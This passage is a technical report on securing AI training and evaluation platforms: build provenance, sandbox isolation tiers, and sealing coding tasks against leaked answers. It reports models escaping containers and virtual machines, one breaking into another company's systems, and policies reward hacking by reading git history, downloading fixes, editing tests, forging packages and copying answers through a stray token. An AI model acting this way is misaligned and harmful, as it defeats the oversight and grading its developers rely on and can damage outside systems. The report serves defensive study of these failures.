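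At Level 2, the build must run on a hosted service that generates and signs the provenance itself. If an attacker later alters the artifact, its digest no longer matches the one in the provenance, and editing the provenance invalidates the signature. The packages uploaded directly to PyPI in the March attack on LiteLLM would fail verification. Level 2 does little to prevent interference during the build. The service must have some protection against users who tamper with provenance, but SLSA states that an attack "may be easy to perform".

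Level 3 addresses interference during the build. The platform must give every build a fresh environment, stop builds from influencing one another even within the same project, and keep its signing keys away from user-defined steps. The provenance must also list every parameter an outsider could use to change the build. These rules would have stopped the Ultralytics attackers from poisoning the release workflow's cache. SLSA recommends that either only the trusted part of the platform writes to a cache, or each cache entry has its own Level 3 provenance.

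Level 3 does not cover a compromise of the build platform itself. Using fresh workers would have removed the SolarWinds malware after each build, but an intruder who controlled the software that creates the workers could have put it back. SLSA's *Current activities* describes a draft track for detecting tampering with the build machine. Level 3 also does not cover the quality of the source code, and an artifact can reach it with dependencies at Level 0. SLSA rates each build separately because a rule covering all dependencies would force the industry to start with the oldest and least risky components.

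The levels protect users only if someone compares the provenance with what it should contain. According to the specification, "provenance doesn't do anything unless somebody inspects it". SLSA's verification procedure includes a comparison with the expected repository, which might have exposed LiteLLM's release of October 2026. The registry, the user or a monitoring service has to make that comparison.

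The 2021 draft had a Level 4, which required hermetic builds and a complete list of dependencies. Builds also had to be reproducible unless the engineers could justify an exception. SLSA postponed these requirements to finish version 1.0 in a reasonable time. Hermetic builds in particular require substantial changes to the platform and to every build. The current specification lists the postponed requirements as candidates for a future Level 4. SLSA (2025) released the latest version, 1.2, in November 2025. It restored rules for source code, including review by two people at the highest source level, but kept the number of build levels at three.

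Small projects can now reach Level 3. The programmer songmu (2026), in *GitHub Actions上で証明書を付与するサプライチェーン構築*, calls it fairly easy to reach on GitHub's build service with the right settings. It gives an AI developer limited assurance, however, because a Level 3 build may download anything while it runs. A task image with perfect Level 3 provenance can therefore contain whichever package versions were newest when it was built.

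### SolarWinds's parallel builds

SolarWinds adopted much of what SLSA had postponed. In June 2022 it announced a build system based on four principles. Build environments destroy themselves after one task. The system can build products deterministically, with identical results each time. It also builds them in parallel, so that the company can compare the results and detect unexpected changes. The fourth principle is to keep detailed records.

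The 2020 malware waited on a server for a build to begin. In the new system, it would have to enter a worker after the worker starts, finish before the worker disappears, and make the same change in every parallel build. How much protection this gives depends heavily on how different the builds are. SolarWinds called the environments "duplicate" in 2023, and exact duplicates have the same weaknesses. In SLSA's example, several rebuilders run the same pipeline software, and if a build request can trigger a flaw in that software, one attacker can compromise them all.

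Grading suits this kind of comparison better than rollouts, which are too random. After a rollout ends, the platform could save the final state of the files and run the tests again on a separate machine that no policy has had access to. A different reward would point to an unreliable test, a faulty machine or interference with the grader. Repeating the tests for one rollout in a hundred would add about 1% to the compute used for grading. It would expose tampering that affects thousands of rollouts but would probably miss a single case.

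### A provenance record for a task image

The table shows the record that a build platform might produce for an imaginary container image with a Django bug. The field names come from SLSA's provenance format.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| subject | Image "django-task-17", digest 5e1f… | Ties the record to one exact image |
| predicateType | SLSA provenance, version 1 | Tells the verifier how to read the other fields |
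| buildType | Container build from a repository | Identifies the procedure and the meaning of its parameters |
| externalParameters | Repository "task-images", branch "main", build file for task 17 | Lists what the requester chose; the verifier compares each value with the expected one |
| internalParameters | Worker size, build engine options | Helps engineers debug or repeat the build; optional |
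| resolvedDependencies | Commit 7fd1…, Python base image a09c… | Lists what the build fetched; may be incomplete |
| builder | Internal image builder, hardened mode | Names the platform that the verifier has to trust |
| metadata | Build 48213, 3 November 2026, 09:14 to 09:21 | Leads investigators to the right logs |
| byproducts | Digest of the build log | Preserves evidence that engineers cannot easily recreate |

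The platform signs the whole record. Before starting a sandbox, the training software would check the signature, compare the record's subject with the image's digest, and look up the trust level assigned to this builder. It would then check the repository, branch and build file.

Suppose the build file installs "litellm" without specifying a version. An image built on the morning of 24 March 2026 could contain the malicious release, while one built the day before would not. The provenance records for both images would show the same external parameters and pass the same checks. They would differ only in their resolved dependencies, which even Level 3 requires to be listed only on a best-effort basis. A developer who wants to find affected images after an attack should therefore go beyond the standard and record the digest of every installed package.

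VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations* explains that no single part of a Bazel build system has all the provenance fields, so collecting them takes some work. For instance, the artifact store has the digests, while the build service has the builder's identity and the source. BuildKit, which many container builds use, can also record which secrets a build used, without their values. This record would help engineers decide which credentials to replace after a compromise.

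DeepSeek's method of making environments fits the format badly. When an agent prepares a sandbox interactively and the platform saves the result, the only "parameters" are the agent's commands. SLSA warns that a list of commands is impractical to verify, because it changes with every build and a verifier has nothing to compare it with. The developer could instead have the agent write its steps into a build file, commit that file to a repository, and build the final image from it on a clean worker. This takes extra time for each environment but gives reviewers a file to read.

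Checking so many records is another obstacle. Kubernetes, the open-source software that runs containers on many large clusters, has signed its own images for years. Kubernetes' *One Signed Answer* (2026) explains that this signature shows only that an image went through the official release process. To check how it was built, a user has to know the right builder, signer and repository for every project, and few people bother. Kubernetes now publishes verification summaries, an SLSA format in which one trusted verifier examines the full provenance and signs the result. With these summaries, a platform that starts as many sandboxes as DeepSeek's would need only one simple check per start. But anyone who compromised the verifier could get a bad image accepted everywhere.

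### Level 3 rules in a training cluster

In SLSA, the tenant is the untrusted user who decides what a build does, and the control plane is the trusted software that starts builds and writes provenance. In a training cluster, the policy is the tenant, each rollout is a build, and the control plane is the software that starts sandboxes, runs the grader and keeps the records.

At Level 3, concurrent builds must not influence one another. OpenAI's shared package server broke this rule when rollouts used it to exchange messages. A build also must not affect the environment of a later one, so a platform can prepare sandboxes in advance but must not reuse one for another rollout. Using a cache must not change a build's result. Rollouts should therefore have no write access to a package or image cache, and the cache should identify its entries by digest, since two packages can share a name.

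The isolation rule can't apply to the trainer, because training works by letting past rollouts influence future ones. Engineers can close the other channels between rollouts, but for this one the best they can do is record which rollouts went into each checkpoint and filter out bad ones before the update.

The rule about signing keys carries over more easily. If the control plane signs a record of each rollout, listing the image, network rules, grader and reward, the signing key and any credential that could obtain a new one must stay outside the sandbox. With Sigstore, that includes the login that proves the control plane's identity, since a policy that obtained it could request a certificate and sign false records. SLSA's requirements cover every system that helps write provenance. On a training platform, these would include the software on each host machine that reports which image it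 started.

SLSA lets a build report the digest of its own output, an exception that would be dangerous in training. In a software build, a false report doesn't help an attacker, because the record would still name the attacker's repository and the verifier would reject it. In a rollout, the output that matters is the test result, and a policy that could report its own result could give itself any reward. The control plane therefore has to obtain the result from a grader that the policy cannot alter.

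### Provenance for models, and suspect workloads

Chaudhuri and colleagues proposed in 2024 that Google extend its existing tools, including Binary Authorization for Borg, SLSA and Sigstore, to AI models. The provenance records would cover a model's data sets as well as its code. They also want to record each data set's "lineage", a history of what engineers did to it before training, such as removing duplicates or adding examples that another model generated. A developer who discovers a poisoned data set could use this history to find the models trained on it. The same records could help with copyright questions.

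The Coalition for Secure AI's provenance record covers parts of this, as does the signing library that Google and its partners launched in 2025. The library puts the digests of all of a model's files into one signed list.

Google's white paper explicitly excludes the quality of a model's behaviour. That limit is reasonable for a paper about tampering, where the danger comes from someone who alters the model or its data, but it leaves a gap when the model's own actions are the danger. SLSA has a similar limit. It covers hostile tenants who run arbitrary code, but only to stop them from corrupting other people's builds or forging provenance. Otherwise, Level 3 guarantees only that a "well-intentioned build" runs securely. Level 3 allows a build to call outside services, and SLSA does not cover misuse of the platform for other work or attacks that make the platform unavailable.

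Several incidents at DeepSeek fall outside these rules. The policy that damaged the file system forced a shutdown, and SLSA does not cover availability. A policy can search for reachable package mirrors without forging a record or affecting another rollout. If a policy exploits a weak test inside its own sandbox, a Level 3 platform would correctly record the image, the grader and a reward of 1. Engineers could later use those records to find the checkpoints that learned from the weak test, but only after someone had noticed the cheating by other means.

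## 2018 to 2026: from containers to virtual machines as training sandboxes

Signed records can identify the image a rollout used, but the sandbox has to keep the rollout's commands away from the host machine. In 2018, the usual sandbox for untrusted code on Linux was a container. That year, Google released gVisor, which places a second kernel between a container and its host, and Amazon released Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines that start quickly. Both isolate code more strongly than an ordinary container, and large cloud providers now commonly use one or the other. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* that many open-source agent tools still rely on ordinary Docker containers for speed and compatibility.

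### Tool, host and network isolation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Its protocol in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* splits sandbox design into three decisions. Tool isolation limits which tools a model can call and whether it can run code. Host isolation prevents the model's code from escaping to the underlying machine or damaging it. Network isolation controls which other systems the code can reach.

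A virtual machine with an open internet connection has good host isolation but no network isolation. A model that can only use a calculator hardly needs either. The isolation tiers compared in this section are classes of sandbox ranked only by host isolation.

AISI offers plugins for Docker containers, Kubernetes clusters and, for high-risk evaluations, full virtual machines. With all of them, the model and the evaluation software stay outside the sandbox and send commands into it. A model that takes over its sandbox therefore doesn't automatically control the evaluation software. It can still influence what that software reads, and AISI expects that models may one day use this to attack the software. The same risk exists in training, where a grader reads files the policy wrote.

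### The isolation tiers

The approximate start times in this table come from *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), which compares sandboxes for code that AI agents run on a developer's computer.

| Tier | What enforces the boundary | What an attacker would have to defeat | Start time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | Host kernel, with rules for one process | Host kernel or the supervising program | 6 ms | No system image of its own |
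| Container | Host kernel, with a separate view of files, processes and network | Host kernel, container software or a careless setting | 300 ms | All containers share one kernel |
| Container with gVisor | A second kernel that runs as an ordinary program | gVisor, then the host kernel | 200 ms | Slower system calls; trouble with some build tools |
| MicroVM | Processor and hypervisor, with few virtual devices | Hypervisor or device code | 100 ms | Extra memory for each sandbox; Linux only |
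| Full virtual machine | Processor and hypervisor, with the devices of a whole computer | The same, with far more device code | Longer | Most memory and processing |
| Separate hardware or network | Physical separation and network equipment | Whatever service connects the two sides | Depends on the sandbox inside | Whole machines |

Programs use system calls to get services from the kernel, such as opening a file. Linux can attach rules to a single process that block some of these calls or limit which files and network ports it may use. Sandlock combines such rules with a supervising program for decisions that depend on what the process does as it runs. It did not measurably slow a test database. But Wang and Zheng trust the host kernel completely, and exclude kernel flaws and deliberate exhaustion of kernel resources from their threat model. Those exclusions are reasonable for a developer's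 workstation, but in a training run with millions of rollouts, some policy will probably run into one of the excluded cases. A restricted process is more useful there as an extra layer inside another sandbox, for example around the part of a grader that opens the policy's files.

A container gives a program its own file system, process list and network, and limits its memory and processor time. Docker also blocks some system calls by default, though shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* reports that it still allows about 300 of some 340. The allowed calls run the host kernel's code, so a flaw in any of them can break the container's isolation. A bad setting can also break it. Marchand and colleagues describe a 2024 hacking evaluation in which OpenAI's o1 model found a Docker control interface that engineers had left exposed and used it to read protected files.

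gVisor answers most system calls itself and passes only a limited set of requests to the host. Google chose it for the Django tutorial because one escape from a standard container could compromise the whole machine. The tutorial also runs the policy's script without administrator rights. Another setting is fit only for a lesson: the router that assigns sandboxes accepts requests without authentication, and the network rule doesn't stop a sandbox from contacting it. In a real run, one rollout might be able to send commands to another's sandbox.

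A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor keeps its memory separate from the host's. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, supplies virtual devices such as disks and network cards. Firecracker supplies only a few, because each device adds code that an attacker could exploit. It therefore lacks some ordinary features, such as the usual way of sharing a folder with the host, so DeepSeek had to build separate disk storage for it. Kata Containers, another project from the same period, puts a small virtual machine behind the normal container interface, so cluster software can start it like any other container.

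Full virtual machines can run Android or a graphical desktop. They are not necessarily safer than microVMs, because they emulate more devices that an attacker could exploit. Separate hardware protects the trainer and the model's weights from the sandboxes, but rollouts that share a sandbox machine still need one of the other tiers to isolate them from each other.

Huang and colleagues report that microVMs start more slowly than containers at DeepSeek, the opposite of the order in the table. Start times depend heavily on how a platform loads its images. In one of DeepSeek's tests, 8,192 containers finished their tasks in about 35 minutes when machines fetched image files only as needed, and in more than an hour when machines downloaded complete images first. The few tenths of a second between tiers matter little by comparison, and memory use is a more serious concern.

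### DeepSeek's four backends

DeepSeek's platform, DSec, offers four kinds of sandbox, and the researchers or software that request one have to choose the right kind for the task.

Short tasks, such as programming-contest problems and tests of GPU code, use a backend called FnCall. It runs each task in an existing container, makes a "best-effort" attempt to clean up, and then reuses the container. This is fast, but DeepSeek gives FnCall the lowest isolation rating of the four backends. SLSA Level 3 would not allow such reuse.

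Software engineering and general tool-use tasks run in ordinary containers. Security tasks and tasks that operate a computer's screen run in Firecracker microVMs. Android and other complete operating systems need full virtual machines, which DeepSeek runs with QEMU, a program that emulates a whole computer.

DeepSeek also runs its containers, including those for FnCall, inside larger QEMU virtual machines. A policy that escaped its container could therefore interfere with other rollouts in the same virtual machine, but it would have to break out of the virtual machine as well to control the physical computer.

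A service called the API server is the single gateway between DeepSeek's trusted training servers and its sandboxes, and it receives every request for a sandbox. After an identity check, the platform picks a machine with spare capacity. A program on that machine sets up storage and network rules and starts the sandbox. Later commands also go through the API server to the machine, then to a small proxy inside the sandbox, which passes them to a shell. Only FnCall runs tasks without the proxy.

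Sending all traffic through the API server gives DeepSeek one place to check and record it. This also makes the server an obvious target, since it handles replies from sandboxes that a policy may control. The server keeps no information about individual sandboxes, so DeepSeek can replace a copy of it without interrupting them.

With its V4.1 model, DeepSeek moved part of the training software across this boundary. The agent loop, which passes messages between the policy and its tools, used to run on the trusted servers. When another job displaced the training job, the loop was lost even though the sandbox survived. The loop now runs on DSec, with the agent's software in the sandbox and a control program in a separate container, and these two hold the only complete state of the rollout. Interruptions now lose less work, but the design departs from AISI's rule of keeping such software outside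 the sandbox. A policy that took over its sandbox could interfere with part of the state from which training resumes.

### What 380,000 sandboxes cost

DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one machine. At these densities, the platform's peak of 380,000 sandboxes would need at least 119 machines if all were containers, or 475 if all were microVMs. One unit of the platform has about 160 machines.

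A mixture is possible, with each microVM taking the space of four containers. If *m* of the 380,000 sandboxes are microVMs, they fit when

(380,000 − *m*) + 4*m* ≤ 160 × 3,200.

The right-hand side is 512,000, so *m* can be at most 44,000, or about 12% of the total. This estimate is rough because the densities are levels at which the platform has run stably and may not be its limits, and because DeepSeek rents cloud machines to absorb some of the peak. On one machine during a sample day, the actual peaks were 1,048 containers and 524 microVMs.

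Memory accounts for much of the difference. Each machine has about 1.5 terabytes, which works out at roughly half a gigabyte per container or two gigabytes per microVM. The processor is less of a constraint, because about 90% of sandboxes use on average no more than 5% of the processor time they requested. They spend most of their time waiting for the model to write the next command.

MicroVMs waste memory in two ways. The host and the virtual machine may each store a copy of the same file, and the virtual machine keeps memory it no longer needs. In a test, letting microVMs share the host's copy cut peak memory use by 40% but raised peak processor use from 26.5% to 41.4%. DeepSeek already does this in production, so the figure of 800 probably includes the saving. A developer who moved from containers to microVMs without a similar optimization could need more than four times as many machines.

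### Crashes without an attack

The text search at DeepSeek crashed a kernel by reading a file in which Linux exposes the kernel's internal state. Another policy was supposed to attack a separate virtual machine but ran the commands in its own container and crashed the kernel there. DeepSeek's guide assigns security tasks to microVMs, so this crash also shows the danger of letting whoever requests a sandbox choose its type. A third policy started a command that prints text forever, and the platform saved tens of gigabytes of its output.

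A microVM would have confined each crash to one rollout. The endless output required a limit on what the platform records, which no isolation tier provides.

Accidental crashes are a weak reason to use microVMs. At DeepSeek's scale, a one-in-a-million fault would cause about three crashes a day. With 3,200 containers on each kernel, those crashes would end at most 9,600 rollouts, or about 0.3% of the day's work. The risk from policies that search for answers is a better reason, because a policy that escapes its container can read other rollouts' files or change its own reward.

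DeepSeek has tried to stop such searches with AppArmor, a Linux feature that limits which files and communication sockets a process may use, even if the process has administrator rights inside the sandbox. The rules cover the platform's logs and the sockets that carry commands into the sandbox. Policies had sent forged messages to those sockets, made to look as if they came from the user. The host kernel enforces the rules, so they depend on the same code as the container does. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are not a general defence against destructive behaviour such as triggering kernel bugs. Keeping the logs outside the sandbox would be safer where possible, because the policy would then have no logs to find.

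### How often models escape

Marchand and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, built a benchmark of 18 container escapes. Each container has a known weakness, such as an unsafe setting, faulty container software or an unpatched kernel, and runs inside a virtual machine that confines any model that escapes. The researchers tell the model that its goal is to escape, but not which weakness is present. It succeeds if it reads a particular file outside the container.

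In the first round, each model made five attempts at every task. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about half the time, while the small open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 16% of the time. No model solved any task in the two hardest groups. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* estimated in March 2026 that the hardest tasks would take an experienced professional one to two hours.

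That result lasted less than two months. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, solved every task at least once. About five in six of its attempts succeeded, and in all 14 failures the sandbox had stopped responding after the model damaged it. The newer models could use up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt, 40 times the original limit, so better models account for only part of the improvement. But a training run also gives policies many attempts, and most attempts in the first round cost around a dollar.

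These rates do not predict how often a model would escape from a well-maintained container, because every container in the benchmark had a deliberate flaw. But careful engineers also leave flaws by accident. While building the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues found four escape routes they had not intended, including default passwords on the surrounding virtual machine.

Virtual machines have also failed. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes how an engineer at the security company asked GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to escape from a QEMU virtual machine. The engineer counted three escapes. In the first, the model used a known kernel flaw but froze the host before finishing. After the engineer updated the kernel, the model got out through flaws in a networking library that the Linux distribution had not yet fixed. After the engineer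 installed the newest version of QEMU, the model escaped again using several previously unreported flaws.

The same model failed to escape from Firecracker, although it did lock up the host through kernel flaws that newer versions had already fixed. The failed escape supports the case for fewer virtual devices, but this was one engineer's test on one computer, with an older Linux distribution and some processor protections switched off. The model also ran on the host and sent its commands into the virtual machine, so it may have had more information about the host than it would during a rollout. Trail of Bits acknowledges that the model might have escaped with more time.

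A model may also break out of its sandbox without being asked to. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in an outside partner's sandbox during a test and read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

### When a container is still defensible

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk of a deployment into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. For a container in a training run, the likelihood depends on how good the policy is at hacking, how up to date the kernel is and how the container is configured. The damage depends on what else uses the same kernel and what the machine can reach.

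According to Marchand and colleagues, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends a hypervisor as the minimum boundary, with containers inside it to remove further privileges. DeepSeek's containers meet this standard, but an escape from one still exposes every rollout in the same virtual machine.

That is defensible for ordinary coding tasks if the policy is poor at hacking and the virtual machine holds only rollouts from one training job. The machine should contain no credentials, graders or reference answers, and something outside it should enforce the network rules. Even then, a policy might find another attempt at the same task in a neighboring container and copy the solution. Training methods that compare several attempts at each task make this more likely, so the platform should place those attempts in different virtual machines. Smaller virtual machines with perhaps 50 containers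 each would also limit the damage, and would use much less memory than one microVM per rollout.

A container is hard to justify for security tasks, which teach the policy the skills it would need to escape, or for any model that does well on the escape benchmark. Engineers should also reconsider the choice during a long run, because training makes the policy more capable and a container that held an early checkpoint may not hold a later one. Running the escape benchmark on occasional checkpoints would give some warning.

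### OpenAI's rule of July 2026

OpenAI's research container service ran both training and evaluation workloads. OpenAI reports that on 9 July 2026, two agents in a hacking evaluation separately gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. On 19 July, agents used a recently published kernel flaw to escape a container and take over its host machine.

On 20 July, after learning that its agents had reached the internet and broken into another company's systems, OpenAI required every workload in the service to run in a microVM. At first, it also blocked all outbound network access from these workloads.

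The new rule alone would not have prevented the escape of 19 July, because it covered the workloads that used the shared package server, and the escape started in a container that ran the server. OpenAI's longer-term plan addresses this gap by isolating, restricting or replacing such services. It also puts two independent layers of network controls around high-risk code, one at the sandbox and one across the cluster, so that a policy that escapes its microVM still faces another barrier.

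In August OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it now also requires stronger isolation for software that a model's output could compromise, which would include a grader that opens files from a rollout. The strictest rules apply to all cyber-related work and to Astra, a model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads had yet to move to the new sandboxes.

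## 2024 to 2026: sealing the task environment, and what leaked into it

A microVM isolates a policy from the host machine, but it does not hide answers already in the sandbox. Many coding tasks come from bugs that open-source developers have since fixed, and a copy of the repository may contain the fix. Between 2024 and 2026, several teams found their models copying these fixes. They responded by making task environments hermetic in the build engineer's sense, with every input set beforehand and no network access during the work.

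### Sealing one bug-fixing task

Suppose a developer wants to train a policy on a Django bug whose fix is public. The policy should get the repository as it stood just before the fix and everything it needs to run the code, but no copy of the fix. The developer would do the following, leaving the network on until the last step.

1. Choose a base image and refer to it by its digest, so that every rollout starts from the same files.
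2. Install the packages and tools that the code needs, in versions from the time of the bug.
3. Install whatever the tests need as well, including data they would otherwise download.
4. Replace the repository's history with a single commit that holds the faulty code.
5. Move the hidden tests, the reference fix and the grading program out of the sandbox.
6. Switch off the network, then confirm that the tests fail on the faulty code and pass with the reference fix.

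In a comparison by Du and colleagues, grading took a median of 3.8 seconds with packaged test dependencies and 2.7 seconds without. They kept the packaged dependencies anyway, because a reward that depends on an outside server can change when the server does.

Even with the grader outside the sandbox, the tests have to run the policy's code somewhere. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revision of a popular set of bug-fixing tasks, the platform saves the model's changes as a patch, applies the patch to a fresh copy of the image, and runs the tests there. Anything else the model did to its own sandbox has no effect on the grade. The original version ran the tests in the sandbox the model had used, where a scripted agent could leave the bug in place and get full marks by replacing the Python interpreter.

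A clean copy does not make the submitted code safe to run. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of longer projects, therefore treats that code as hostile. Its grader rebuilds the program from the agent's source files and runs it under an account that cannot read the expected outputs or write to the reward file. Before computing the score, the grader also stops any process the agent left running.

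### Future commits in the repository

Git records each change to a software project as a commit. Developers who prepare a task often copy the whole repository and set the files back to the commit before the fix. The later commits remain in git's database, and a model with a shell can list them without network access. Researchers reported this leak in SWE-bench in 2025. The benchmark's maintainers had tried to hide future commits, but their code missed some. Dan and colleagues note that the same leak later appeared in SWE-Bench Pro, the harder successor that they revised.

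Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, measured how often models used such leaks in evaluations. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an automated auditor that read 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The auditor could not see which attempts had passed. In 57% of the attempts the model found the fix on the public web, and in 9% it took the fix from the git history. Among successful attempts, 63% had retrieved the answer. Cursor then sealed the git history and restricted network access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

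These figures imply that Opus 4.8 often looked up answers it could have worked out. If 63% of its successes came from retrieval, it retrieved the fix for about 55% of all tasks, yet sealing the environment lowered its score by only 14 points. It could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix. Dan and colleagues found something similar with another frontier model, which copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. The drop in score therefore understates how often a model looks up answers, and developers have to read the transcripts to find the rate.

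The rate also varies widely between models and set-ups. When Dan and colleagues left the network open for Claude Opus 5, only 5% of its attempts contacted code-hosting sites. Jain found that attempts became more frequent when the prompt told the model to work without stopping.

To close the history leak, Cursor deletes the git data, creates a new repository with one commit, and restores the original history for scoring. Some projects need the history during scoring, for example to compute a version number from git's tags. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, took a similar approach when it tested models on SWE-Bench Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the original history stays in a hidden directory of the same container until grading. A policy that searched the whole file system could find it there, so storing the history outside the sandbox would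 be safer.

Reducing a repository to a single commit also removes information that an honest engineer would use. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding model, includes instructions for a judge that looks for cheating in containers with full commit history and an open network. The instructions classify reading past commits as normal debugging and reading the future fix as a leak, and identify confusing the two as the most common cause of false alarms.

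*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that removes later commits but keeps earlier ones. It deletes every branch, tag and link to a remote copy, clears git's log of earlier positions, and then erases all commits that the current one does not build on. The platform lets a rollout continue if the clean-up fails, so that a slow deletion cannot kill it. Because such a failure would otherwise go unnoticed, the platform then checks that no branches, tags or remote links remain. In an earlier run, this check revealed after 240 training steps that the history had never been removed.

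### How training amplifies a leak

Arctic-SWE is a training system from the data company Snowflake and several universities. To measure how a leak affects evaluation, Liu and colleagues ran a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on SWE-Bench Pro for 60 trials with the history and network open, and 60 with both sealed.

| | Open | Sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 39 | 30 |
| Solved by cheating | 19 | 0 |
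| Found the fix in the git history | 17 | 0 |
| Fetched source code over the network | 7 | 0 |
| Read the hidden tests | 13 | 0 |

Some attempts used several routes. Sixty trials are too few to measure the gap between 65% and 50% precisely, but the transcripts show that nearly half of the open successes involved cheating.

Liu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model with the same leak, leaving future commits in place. The share of rollouts using a git command that reached past the current commit rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. This behaviour added 0.30 to mean reward.

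A behavior that appears in 5% of rollouts is common enough for training to reinforce. With eight rollouts per task, about a third of groups will contain at least one that looks ahead, if the rollouts are independent. When that rollout succeeds and most others in its group fail, the trainer reinforces looking ahead. More groups then contain an example, and the behavior spreads until nearly every rollout does it.

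Liu and colleagues conclude that a leak does more lasting damage in training than in evaluation. A developer can correct an inflated test score by sealing the environment and rerunning the test, but "a policy that has learned to retrieve has to be retrained". The rise from 5% to 99% was measured in one run and counts commands that looked ahead, not all of which necessarily led to a copied fix. Still, a rise that large is hard to explain unless the reward encouraged looking ahead. An evaluation leak can also have lasting effects if the developer uses the inflated score to choose a checkpoint.

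Sealing the environment after a model has learned to look for answers to copy may not remove the habit. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of coding models, cites findings that models keep looking for answers when the network is off, but do so less when the prompt names the forbidden sources. A model in a sealed sandbox may waste time on such searches, and it could resume copying once back in an open one.

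### Newer releases, leftovers and stray credentials

Future versions of a program can also reach the sandbox as packages. If a bug in version 4.1 of a library was fixed in 4.2, a policy with access to the public registry can install 4.2 and read the fix. DeepSeek's policies did this when they looked for existing versions of their assigned code, and Huang and colleagues also saw them fetch code hosted on GitHub through a proxy meant for Go packages. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, lists package archives among the places where agents look up fixes. Cursor's sealed environment still allowed access to package registries, so it may have left this path partly open. Installing all packages beforehand closes this path. If a task requires the policy to install packages itself, the proxy should withhold releases published after the task's date.

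A tool can reveal that a solution exists even if it doesn't contain the solution. Jain describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data files. The image contained a copy of jq built after the bug was fixed. The model tried to reproduce the bug with it, failed, inferred that someone had already solved the problem, and searched for the solution. The environment should therefore pin the versions of its tools as well as its libraries.

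People who build environments also accidentally leave files in them. Dan and colleagues repaired 40 SWE-Bench Pro images in their first round of work, some because test and fixture files had leaked into them. An environment can also contain the answer in a slightly different form. In tasks where an agent must speed up a piece of code, *Multi-step SWE* removes the existing fast version and also its variants for other types of processor, which the agent could otherwise adapt.

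A credential can give agents access to material outside an environment that looks closed. *SlackBench* (2026) tests agents on projects that combine a code repository with workplace chat. During development, the researchers gave agents a private GitHub token that also worked for the repository holding the benchmark's questions and reference answers. A few agents went straight to that repository and copied the answers. The token should have covered only the repositories that the tasks needed, and the same lesson applies to the owner's token at LiteLLM.

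### LEGO-RL's six failures

In August 2026 Du and colleagues published a list of the ways rewards went wrong while they developed LEGO-RL. In half of them the policy found a shortcut, and in the other half the environment gave a reward that had little to do with the policy's work.

| Failure | Incidence before the defence | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Policy reads the git history | 4.6–20.5% | Show one commit during the rollout; restore the history for grading |
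| Policy downloads the fix | 1.9% | Set network rules for each phase, in a separate program that the policy cannot change |
| Policy edits test files | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold the tests until grading; undo edits to test files |
| Grader applies the reference fix | 2.5% | Remove the affected tasks; raise an alert if rewards stop varying |
| Grader needs the network | Not measured | Package everything the grader uses |
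| Repository is only partly built | Not measured | Stop at the first build error and report a setup failure |

Cheating through the git history was up to ten times as common as downloading the fix, so blocking only network access would not have stopped most of the cheating. Cursor found the reverse with Opus 4.8, which downloaded the fix more often than it used the git history.

Undoing edits to test files needs care because legitimate fixes sometimes change those files too. The original SWE-Bench Pro grader could not add its hidden tests if the agent had edited a fixture that those tests also touch. Dan and colleagues counted 44 runs, across two models, that failed for this reason. They fixed the problem by restoring every file the hidden tests touch before adding the tests.

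When a grader applies the reference fix itself, every rollout can pass, and the task then teaches the model nothing. It is worse if a few rollouts crash and receive a zero, because training then reinforces whatever the others happened to do. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their defences address the failures they saw and may not stop new ones.

### Tasks that lack an input

A hermetic environment needs to contain everything required to solve its task. If a necessary package, data file or fact is missing, the only rollouts that earn a reward are those in which the policy cheats.

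Dan and colleagues found that, with the network closed, some agents that could not download a dependency made a fake one. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so on three tasks, by inventing checksum entries or editing the store of downloaded packages, and Opus 5 and the open-weight model Inkling forged a package version. All these attempts passed in the agents' own sandboxes but failed in the clean copy. Training without a clean copy would have reinforced the forgeries. Even a clean copy would accept a fake library that the agent put inside its patch, so the researchers also inspect patches for fake libraries.

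Sealing the environment can also cut tests off from inputs they need. When Liu and colleagues sealed the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the human-screened version of the benchmark, nine could no longer be graded because their tests contacted live websites and timed out whatever the model submitted. The team excluded these nine along with eight others that had unrelated faults, such as a reference fix that failed its own tests. The revised SWE-Bench Pro instead reopens the network during grading, because 32 of its tasks download something then. This keeps the tasks but makes their grades depend on outside servers.

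The input most often missing from a task may be a sentence in its description. In SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found 141 tasks whose tests required behaviour, names or files that were missing from the instructions. One task was to list installed Mac applications, and its test required the name "Sample" where a reasonable reading of the instructions gave "Sample.app". A policy can't discover such a requirement honestly, but it could learn it from a leaked test.

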